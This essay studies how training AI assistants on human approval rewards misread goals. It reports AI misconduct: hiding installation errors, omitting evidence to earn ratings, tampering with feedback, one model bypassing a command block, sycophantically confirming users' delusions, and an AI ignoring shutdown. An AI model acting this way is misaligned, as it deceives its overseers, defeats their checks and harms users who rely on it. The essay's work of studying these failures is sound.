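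In a *regressional* effect, selecting for a measure also selects for whatever separates the measure from the goal. If the firm keeps the highest-rated of fifty reports, it gets a good report, but probably also one that the manager read in a good mood. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and follow bell curves. If the two vary equally, each extra point of rating brings half a point of quality on average, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the rating. The manager's one-sided reports are another example, though their advantage is systematic rather than random.

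An *extremal* effect occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which people observed the link between measure and goal. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the assistant ends up writing reports too long to be useful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to be the main reason that true quality in their experiments rose and then fell as they optimized harder.

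A *causal* effect requires something to intervene on the measure rather than just select for it. Suppose reports that cite many figures tend to be good because careful analysts cite figures. An assistant trained to add figures will get better ratings without becoming more careful. The assistant needs no strategy for this, because the training procedure intervenes on the measure.

In an *adversarial* effect, another agent with its own goals influences the measure. An assistant that wanted bigger jobs might realize that the manager needed the forecast and leave it out to keep its ratings high. It would need to understand how the manager judges reports and plan around that. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

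Their experiments also did not measure the gap that matters most to the manager, which is between the ratings and what people really want. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it, so they measured only how far a reward model departs from its raters. The paper acknowledges the other gap and mentions labellers who choose an option that only appears to match their intent. Bigger reward models and more data helped reward models match their raters, but they cannot be expected to bring the ratings closer to what people want, because a reward model that predicted the manager perfectly would also give the one-sided report five stars.

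### Rare but extreme errors in the reward

The damage also depends on how often the reward is wildly wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of true value and an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. With such an error, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward by occasionally producing an output with a huge error, while staying very close to the untrained model and being no more useful. Developers commonly penalize departures from the untrained model to limit such problems, but this penalty would not prevent that behavior. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty can instead make true value arbitrarily high.

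Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubted that real errors are independent of quality. Because a five-star scale has a maximum, heavy tails are a concern for learned rewards without such a limit rather than for the star ratings themselves.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, later dropped the assumption of independence. In one of their examples with heavy-tailed error, true value falls to its minimum as the measure rises. Their light-tailed example, in which both value and error follow bell curves, has a better outcome that they call "benign". If value varies more than error, selecting higher scores keeps increasing true value, but the correlation between score and value among the selected results falls towards zero. Doubling an already high threshold roughly halves that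 correlation. Under these conditions the firm's reports would keep getting better, but differences in their ratings would become less useful for telling which ones were good.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

The manager's bias came from not seeing the forecast. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation in general. In its model, the AI sees everything that happens, while the evaluator sees only some of it, forms a belief about the rest, and compares results on the assumption that this belief is right. RLHF treats these comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

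The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a result, and the paper defines two kinds of failure by comparing the trained AI with a reference:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the AI's results more, on average, than the reference's, and the AI's results look better.
- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the AI's results less, but the results are actually worse. The AI has paid too high a price to make a good impression.

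The main theorem compares the AI that looks best with one that is truly the best possible. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the evaluator follows the logistic choice rule described above. If the AI that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best one does not look best, then the AI that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

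The AI that RLHF selects looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be wider. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so either the overestimate has grown, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate has shrunk, which is overjustification.

The paper illustrates both failures with an AI that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. In the first example, the AI can hide any error messages from an installation. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator has to guess whether the AI hid a failure or never tried. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will teach the AI to hide errors. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. An evaluator who suspects the AI skipped it will teach the AI to print long logs that the evaluator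 would rather not read. An evaluator who becomes more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with the other.

Here, "deceptive" describes the effect on the evaluator and does not require intent by the AI. An assistant that sincerely misread the manager would meet the definition if, compared with the best possible reports, its one-sided reports both looked better to the manager and were overrated by more.

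*RLHS* (2025) extends the analysis, arguing that the same problem arises when evaluators see everything but cannot predict the consequences. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the analysis to language-model agents and restate how large the evaluator's mistake must be. If an agent's work is worth three points less than the best available, it can be rated highest only if evaluators overrate it by at least three points more than they overrate the best. Their remedy is to train a second model to look for deception in the full record of what the agent did.

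Another possible remedy is to work out what the evaluator believed and interpret the approval accordingly. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of the software examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them. The adjusted method found it in three, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) later made the approach somewhat more realistic by assuming that people form beliefs about a few important features of the AI's behaviour rather than about every step.

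Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. In the first software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices cannot show how much they would mind the suppression.

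## Treating approval as evidence instead of reward

The argument assumes that training pushes the assistant towards whatever earns approval. But an assistant that wanted to carry out its principal's wishes would care about approval only as evidence of what the principal wants. This possibility is the best reply to the argument, because such an assistant could report a misread goal even if everyone else was happy with the misreading.

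Suppose this assistant gets the manager's request. The manager's praise suggests they want the project defended, but the weak demand forecast matters a lot if the decision is still open. The assistant can ask whether it is. If it can't reach the manager, it can include the forecast and state at the top how it read the request. Even if it mistakenly sends the one-sided report, gets five stars, and realizes a week later what it left out, it still has a reason to write to the manager, and the high rating doesn't count against doing so.

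### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. The robot starts with a probability for each function the human might have and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Researchers now call this kind of game an *assistance game*.

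Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers what people want from their behaviour, but it assumes that they act as if nobody were watching. That is a poor way to teach a robot. For example, somebody who makes coffee efficiently never shows it where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to explain and the robot to ask, because both gain when the robot knows more.

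In the paper's example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two staples. A robot that started with no idea of the human's preference would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, a robot that infers the human values them about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

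*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to work out when an AI would let a person stop it. In the game, a robot can carry out a plan immediately, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the manager wants the project defended, which would make the one-sided report worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that the manager wants help deciding, which would make it worth −10. Sending the report without asking is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Proposing the report first is worth 6 on average if the manager can tell a good report from a bad one, because the manager will stop a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human decides perfectly, proposing a plan and waiting for the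 human's decision is never worse than acting without asking or doing nothing, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad.

People also make mistakes. If the manager decides wrongly one time in twenty, proposing the report is still worth 5.5 to this assistant. But an assistant that is 99.9 percent sure of its reading expects 9.98 from sending the report and only about 9.5 from proposing it, so it doesn't ask. Sometimes that is the right choice. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

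For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the advantage of waiting over the next best option as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value rises, and E[π′] is the average of that rate. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions track the plan's value. Designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use.

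The manager can't see what the report leaves out, so the manager's decision doesn't depend on the report's value. The manager allows the one-sided report in both cases, so proposing it is worth 2, the same as sending it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who each see only part of the situation. In that version, a rational AI always defers to a human who knows more than it does and never defers to one who knows less. The assistant with the forecast knows more than the manager, so asking "May I send this?" achieves nothing unless it also shows the manager the forecast.

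### How much to believe five stars

How much the assistant learns from approval depends on what it believes about the manager. Suppose it is again 60 percent sure that the manager wants the project defended. It sends the one-sided report and gets five stars. If the manager does want the project defended, the chance of five stars is 90 percent.

One version of the assistant thinks approval is always informed. It expects that a manager who wanted help deciding would notice the omission, and so would give five stars only 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the assistant's confidence in its reading rises from 60 to about 93 percent. After three five-star reports it is 99.9 percent sure, which was enough for it to stop asking in the off-switch example.

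Another version takes into account that this manager likes the project, hasn't seen the forecast and would give five stars 90 percent of the time in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the version's confidence stays at 60 percent however many reports get five stars. If it instead assigns a 50 percent chance to the manager noticing the omission, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 and one five-star rating raises its confidence to 73 percent.

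The second assistant can also make approval informative again. It sends the forecast with the report and asks whether the manager still wants the one-sided version. A manager who wanted help deciding will now usually say no. A yes would raise the assistant's confidence to about 93 percent, and a no would lower it to about 14 percent.

Lang and Forré suggest that uninformed approval can also be treated as approval of what the person believed had happened. The manager believed the report covered all the evidence, so a careful assistant would count the five stars in favour of reports that really do, and would write one next time. To do this, it needs to know what the manager believed. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can describe people's beliefs exactly, and make a preliminary proposal to build an approximate description from large AI models.

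### When the model of the principal is wrong

Both assistants reason correctly from the ratings, and they reach different conclusions only because they have different models of the manager. In the assistance game, catching a misread goal therefore depends on that model. If the model is wrong about which mistakes the manager makes, the assistant will again mistake a misreading that pleases the manager for success.

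The AI can't tell from the ratings which model is right. A five-star rating could come from a manager who wants the project defended and sees everything, or from one who wants advice and missed the forecast. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier result that behaviour can't reveal both what people want and how they choose without further assumptions. The AI can remain uncertain even if the person never errs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an AI watching somebody act as if alone can never become certain of that person's true goal if every action that is best for that goal is also best for another.

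*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when a robot's model of what a human wants is wrong. In the paper's game, a human gives orders, and the robot decides whether to follow them or act on its own estimate of the human's preferences. If the model is correct and the human is imperfect, this robot can do better than one that always obeys. When the model lacked some of the features the human cared about, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and at times it did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, since the robot still learned the right preferences in the end. An assistant that describes managers' wishes only by tone, length and attitude to the project is also missing a feature, because it can't represent a wish for contrary evidence.

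Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks how often an order makes sense under some set of preferences it can represent. If too many orders make no sense, it concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped the robot with missing features and did not hurt the others. But the test detects a problem only when the robot receives orders its model can't explain, and the mistaken assistant's model already predicts the manager's five stars.

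*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that passes the test but fails afterwards. The human repeatedly picks the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as the same action. The robot therefore predicts every order perfectly, but once the trial period ends, it carries out the worse action every time. Similarly, an assistant with a single category for "favourable report" would learn that managers like favourable reports but never distinguish the complete ones from the one-sided ones.

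In Carey's main example, an AI can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human prefers. In 10 percent of games, a programming error reverses a sign, so the AI values the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky option whatever it learns about the human, and it ignores an order to shut down. The human loses 50 in 5 percent of games, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the human could gain in the rest. Although the AI is uncertain about the human's preferences, it treats the faulty part of its model as certain.

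The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions from what it sees. Carey prefers a small, separately verified module that shuts the system down on command. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order raises the human's average to 0.9, but only if the AI can't avoid situations where the human could give the order.

Developers also need a source for their model of the human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled assistance games up to a building game. A standard training method produced an assistant that was no help at all, so the researchers adapted the planning method from AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Their model of the human learned by imitating people. Imitation captures what people do, including approving things they would reject if they knew more, but it doesn't identify which of those choices were mistakes.

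Today's language models have already learned a lot about people's mistakes. In her 2024 talk, Dragan recalled once worrying that a robot told to clean a room would dismantle a house of cards because it didn't know that anybody valued it. Gemini, Google's model, has that knowledge. She now worries that developers can't reliably turn such knowledge into what a model optimizes. They could ask the model what people want, but its answers can change with the wording. She described a model that refused to make people merely think they were happy if it had to explain its answer, but agreed if it only had to say yes or no. Similarly, the manager's assistant could probably explain, if asked, why a pleased manager might have missed something, but whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its training.

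### Teaching the disposition by approval

If developers instil this disposition by rewarding approval, the original argument applies to it too. Suppose an untrained model mentions the forecast in half its reports. Managers give reports that omit the forecast a reward of 1 and reports that mention it 0.6 on average, because some managers resent bad news. Training then cuts the share of reports that mention the forecast from 50 to about 12 percent, under the reweighting rule behind the covariance formula with β at 5.

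Managers may well like it when the assistant says it assumed they wanted short paragraphs, so training would make such statements more common. The assistant would then declare many harmless assumptions but leave out the one that mattered, and it might look more careful throughout.

The strength of this effect depends on how developers collect the ratings. A manager who sees both reports side by side learns about the forecast from one and can notice that the other omits it. This manager sincerely wanted help deciding, so they should prefer the fuller report. RLHF typically uses such comparisons, which lets it reward candour about anything that at least one answer mentions. It can't do so when the model misreads the request the same way every time, because then no answer mentions the forecast.

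Developers could also teach the disposition through written examples, or through practice tasks whose goal they know in advance. To find out whether the training worked, they would still need a check whose results are not used in training. Managers' satisfaction would not be enough, because an assistant that discounts approval and one that seeks it can both satisfy their managers.

### Errors that the AI helps to correct

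Christiano replies that training only has to get the disposition roughly right at first, because a roughly corrigible AI helps to correct its own remaining errors. If he is right, the regress stops.

Christiano does not extend this confidence to assistance games. An AI that acts on its own slightly wrong estimate of someone's long-term values has a reason to resist that person's corrections. He prefers an AI that considers how happy its principal would be with its next action. Such an AI would turn off when told to, because that is what the principal wants at the time. He also thinks that predicting when people would object to being misled is easier than planning a successful deception.

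This works for the manager's report only if the assistant asks itself how the manager would feel about a report that leaves out the forecast, as Christiano's argument requires. The manager would object. But training on ratings teaches the assistant to predict how the manager will rate the report, and the manager will give it five stars.

The assistant also needs some doubt about how it read the request. If it is sure that the manager wants the project defended, leaving out the forecast looks like part of the job, and it sees no error to report. A firm rule to state how it read every request, however obvious the reading seems, would help because it doesn't rely on the assistant's doubts. For a misreading to be caught, the manager would then have to read the statement and object.

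*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that this kind of correction stops when testing reveals no more flaws, even if some remain. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak that appears there, but to build a ship that survives an ocean storm they also need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. AI developers usually fix bad behaviour by adding training examples of it, which removes the behaviour without showing whether its cause is gone. In one of the essay's examples of flaws that could survive such testing, an agent seeks the approval of an imagined overseer and knows that overseer's blind spots. It could avoid everything the overseer would notice and still do things the overseer would reject on reflection.

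According to the essay, each problem caught improves the odds, but the gains should level off quickly. Its conclusion that this route to advanced AI is almost certain to fail rests on the author's rough estimates of how many hidden flaws future designs could have. The point about visible problems doesn't depend on these estimates, because an AI that helps with corrections helps fix errors faster only if it or its principal has noticed them.

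A more recent proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation*, aims to make an AI willing to accept changes to its goals. It scores each action by how well that action would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates, so the AI gains nothing by resisting them. The method made AI systems accept correction in simple grid worlds, and it also worked in language models when given as an instruction in the prompt. In the manager's case, however, nobody has a correction for the AI to accept.

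### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) keeps approval as the reward but changes which action it rewards. At each step, the AI draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses the supervisor's answer only to adjust how likely the AI is to choose the action it asked about.

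Suppose an AI can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating the system records. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1, so the AI learns to press the button. Now suppose the AI asks for a rating of an action drawn separately from the one it takes, and it presses the button half the time. The recorded rating for working is 11 when the AI has pressed the button and 1 when it hasn't, an average of 6. The recorded rating for pressing the button is 10 or 0, an average of 5. Working is therefore rated 1 higher on average, the same gap as with honest ratings. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as with untampered approval, as long as the tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally.

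The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and its feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks that it could move. An ordinary agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent trained on approval of each action, without looking ahead, tampered in 18 percent. Decoupling lowered this to 6 percent, the same as for an agent that couldn't reach its feedback. The researchers also tried penalizing an ordinary agent whenever a detector caught it tampering, but it learned to move each block a little at a time and got past the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

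Decoupling removes an action's influence on its own rating. If the assistant sends the manager a flattering email that lifts every rating that day, the email gets no special credit. The protection fails for actions that raise their own ratings in particular, such as an email persuading the manager that flattering emails are useful. Uesato and colleagues assume that no such actions occur, which they consider too strong an assumption for many real settings.

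They also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate. In the experiments it came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it had no blind spots like the manager's. The method recovers whatever the supervisor approves of, including anything approved by mistake. The manager would give five stars to a proposed "report setting out the benefits of the project" because he doesn't know about the forecast. Decoupling may even make the manager's job harder, because it requires imagining the results of actions that nobody has taken. The manager would object to a proposal that said "leave out the weak demand forecast", but an assistant that had misread the request would have no reason to word it that way.

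## User ratings in deployed assistants

Users of ChatGPT and Claude can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic far more approval data than any single manager could supply. Both companies have published evidence of what these ratings miss. OpenAI's evidence comes from an update it withdrew within days, and Anthropic's comes from a study of how users rated conversations that might have harmed them.

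### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then its flagship model, to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After monitoring early use, OpenAI decided by 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

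OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI had a good reason to try this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it now believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

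Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such a model would learn from answers rated one at a time instead of in pairs, so the user would not have seen what another answer might have included. Lambert suspects that this reward proved too easy to over-optimize. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up, since people click thumbs-down out of frustration but have no equally obvious reason to click thumbs-up. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who, like Shapira and colleagues, suspects that sycophancy arises when people rate answers to their own prompts, which users of thumbs buttons always do.

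OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't compare versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs signal, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

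### The checks before launch

OpenAI had run an A/B test of the update, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing it with the old one. It looked at thumbs ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users preferred, and how people used the product. The results suggested that users liked the new model.

The thumbs ratings in this test came from new conversations, but they were no better at revealing a tendency to flatter users than ratings held out from the training data would have been. The test users probably liked agreeable answers for the same reasons as the users whose ratings had trained the model.

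Training an assistant on thumbs ratings makes a rise in its thumbs-up rate weaker evidence that an update is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that without such training 60 percent of good updates and 20 percent of harmful ones would raise the rate. A rise would then be three times as likely after a good update as after a harmful one. If developers train directly on thumbs ratings, almost any update will raise the rate, perhaps 95 percent of good ones and 90 percent of harmful ones. A rise in the A/B test is then only about 1.06 times as likely after a good update, so it barely helps developers tell which kind they have.

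The other two measures in the test were only slightly more independent of user approval. A side-by-side comparison can reveal what one answer leaves out, but users can still choose the more flattering answer. Usage figures don't depend on anyone clicking a button, but people may use an assistant more because it flatters them. In a short test, all three measures mostly show whether users like the model.

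OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, had a different weakness. Results generally looked good in mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, and its safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users. These checks were not biased toward agreement as users were, so a test for sycophancy could have caught the problem without any change to the training.

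The expert testers came closest to catching the sycophancy. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy, so they could judge the model by more than whether they enjoyed using it. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against good evaluation scores and a good A/B test, and launched because the users who had tried the model liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other checks.

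Lambert finds the choice understandable, because AI researchers make progress by improving measurable scores and find it risky to rely on a gut feeling. One launch is also too little evidence to judge how good a check the testers were. Their unease is less informative if they often felt it about updates that turned out well, and the post-mortem doesn't report how often they did.

### Complaints after launch

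Within three days, users exposed problems that the A/B test had missed, so they could recognize at least some of the mistakes that had pleased them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, offers an explanation: the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy a flattering answer at first but lose patience after several more.

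People could also object in ways that a thumbs rating doesn't record. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave participants scenarios in which an AI feature had gone wrong. Participants readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. For problems that seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some looked for another way to report them, especially if they thought the buttons were only for voting. If ChatGPT's users behave similarly, its thumbs data will underrepresent some of the worst errors. The reaction to GPT-4o's flattery, which Lambert calls a huge backlash, reached OpenAI anyway, but milder flattery might not have provoked one.

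The episode is good evidence that user approval can fail to reveal errors when developers have also trained the model on it. It is weaker evidence about misread goals, because the post-mortem doesn't show what any user wanted. Some may have wanted only encouragement. The model may have correctly identified what the others wanted and still encouraged them, because training rewarded encouragement.

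The episode also does not show that the new version was worse on average. Lambert asks whether it might have been a far better assistant for most interactions and useless only for personal reflection and debate. In that case, the favourable A/B test would have measured the average correctly but not shown where the model failed.

### OpenAI's later tests

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only contrary evidence was testers' impressions. It said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would give hands-on testing more weight. In its first statement, it had also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch flattery that people tire of, but not errors they never discover.

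OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report for its next major model, describes the clearest follow-up. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the scores as a reward signal. It then tested the models on a fixed set of messages, where lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

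Unlike the April tests, these A/B tests measured how many of a random sample of answers were sycophantic, so a flattering answer counted against the model even if the user loved it. But OpenAI was now also using sycophancy scores as a training signal. If the same scoring method supplied both the reward and the test, both would have missed any flattery it failed to recognize. The system card does not make clear how much the two methods differed. The large fall in measured sycophancy does show that OpenAI could reduce the kinds it knew how to measure.

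OpenAI also continued to use user preferences in training. GPT-5 includes a router that chooses which model will answer a question. OpenAI trains the router continually on how often users prefer its responses, when users switch models, and measures of correctness.

Since then OpenAI has tested for related problems. In November 2025, with GPT-5.1, it extended its standard pre-launch review to cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT and answers to people with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, reports tests for these problems that use simulated conversations with deliberately difficult users. It has no separate section on sycophancy.

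In those simulations, one of the new models gave acceptable responses about self-harm 90.1 percent of the time, down from 96.7 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its live experiments, so it released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As before, the live results looked better than those of another check, but this time OpenAI had counted undesirable responses instead of relying on whether users were pleased. The simulations are deliberately harder than ordinary use, so both results may be right.

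OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than the previous model on simulated conversations of this kind. It also includes some evaluations that OpenAI built after training had finished, so their results could not have shaped the model. In one, another AI system blocks a command the model tries to run. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the block, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5 percent of attempts. This held-out check tests whether the model respects restrictions, but it provides little evidence about whether the model understands its principal.

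OpenAI also tests both of these recent models on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Because this set includes only conversations with errors that users noticed and chose to report, a model can improve greatly on it while still making mistakes that users never notice. The GPT-5.6 card partly addresses this by also reporting results on two other sets of questions, one of them drawn from factual conversations in general. On all three sets, an AI grader with web access looks for errors whether or not a user complained.

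### Ratings of potentially disempowering conversations

Anthropic's evidence covers a much larger number of conversations and uses a measure of harm that doesn't depend on ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is the potential for a conversation to disempower the user in one of three ways:

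- *Reality distortion*: the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

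One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's. Anthropic estimates that severe potential occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each category with the baseline share across all rated conversations. They also looked for "actualized" disempowerment, where the user's words suggested that the distortion had happened.

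| What was distorted | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Conversations with disempowerment potential earned more approval than average in all three categories. The pattern held across topics, so it did not arise only because people rate personal conversations higher than technical ones. In this sample, conversations with a thumbs-up were more likely than average to have disempowerment potential, so anyone using ratings to find such conversations would have done better to start with the ones users liked.

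The ratings come only from users who chose to click. Anthropic warns that these users may not be typical and that their ratings probably overrepresent very good and very bad conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The classifiers make mistakes too, and they process only one conversation at a time. A classifier reading the manager's exchange with the assistant could easily miss that the report was one-sided if the forecast never appeared in the transcript.

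Disempowerment potential also differs from a misread goal. Somebody who asks for a breakup message and gets one got what they asked for, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. The closest match to a misread goal that pleases the user is in the reality distortion category, where the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. In one group of severe cases, users described ordinary events as proof of a conspiracy against them and asked questions such as "am I crazy?", and the assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED". If those users sincerely wanted to know, the assistant gave them the wrong kind of help and they thanked it.

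Later research by Anthropic measured sycophancy directly in conversations where people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier found it in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to results quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. In the earlier study, relationships and lifestyle was also the area with the most disempowerment potential. Classifiers can therefore identify areas where an assistant goes wrong, even when its users' ratings do not.

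### Ratings after users acted

The lower ratings in the right-hand column of the table suggest that approval becomes more informative once people have experienced the results. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users resemble the manager who complains after the project disappoints.

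But the study compared different conversations rather than following users from a first rating to a second one. It found the actualized cases partly by looking for expressions of regret. A user who has just written that they regret taking the assistant's advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up, so this selection method explains some of the drop. The study shows that people who recognize a bad outcome rate the conversation poorly, but it doesn't measure how many people ever recognize one, or how many of those return to the same conversation to say so.

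The exception for false beliefs needs similar care because the signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write such things are likely to give high ratings. Even so, these cases show why waiting for consequences is not always enough. Some of the users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of their new beliefs. Most still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. They did not see the consequences as evidence of a mistake, so their approval could not reveal one.

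Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but they raise the possibility that better models make fewer basic errors. Users would then have less reason to complain about such errors, so potentially disempowering conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback even if they were no more frequent in ordinary use. This would match the worked example, in which training removed the visible errors. The trend could also come from changes in who gives feedback or in how freely people discuss personal problems.

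### A preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless

Companies don't have to train on raw user ratings. Anthropic trains reward models, which it calls preference models, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of these models would steer an assistant away from disempowering answers.

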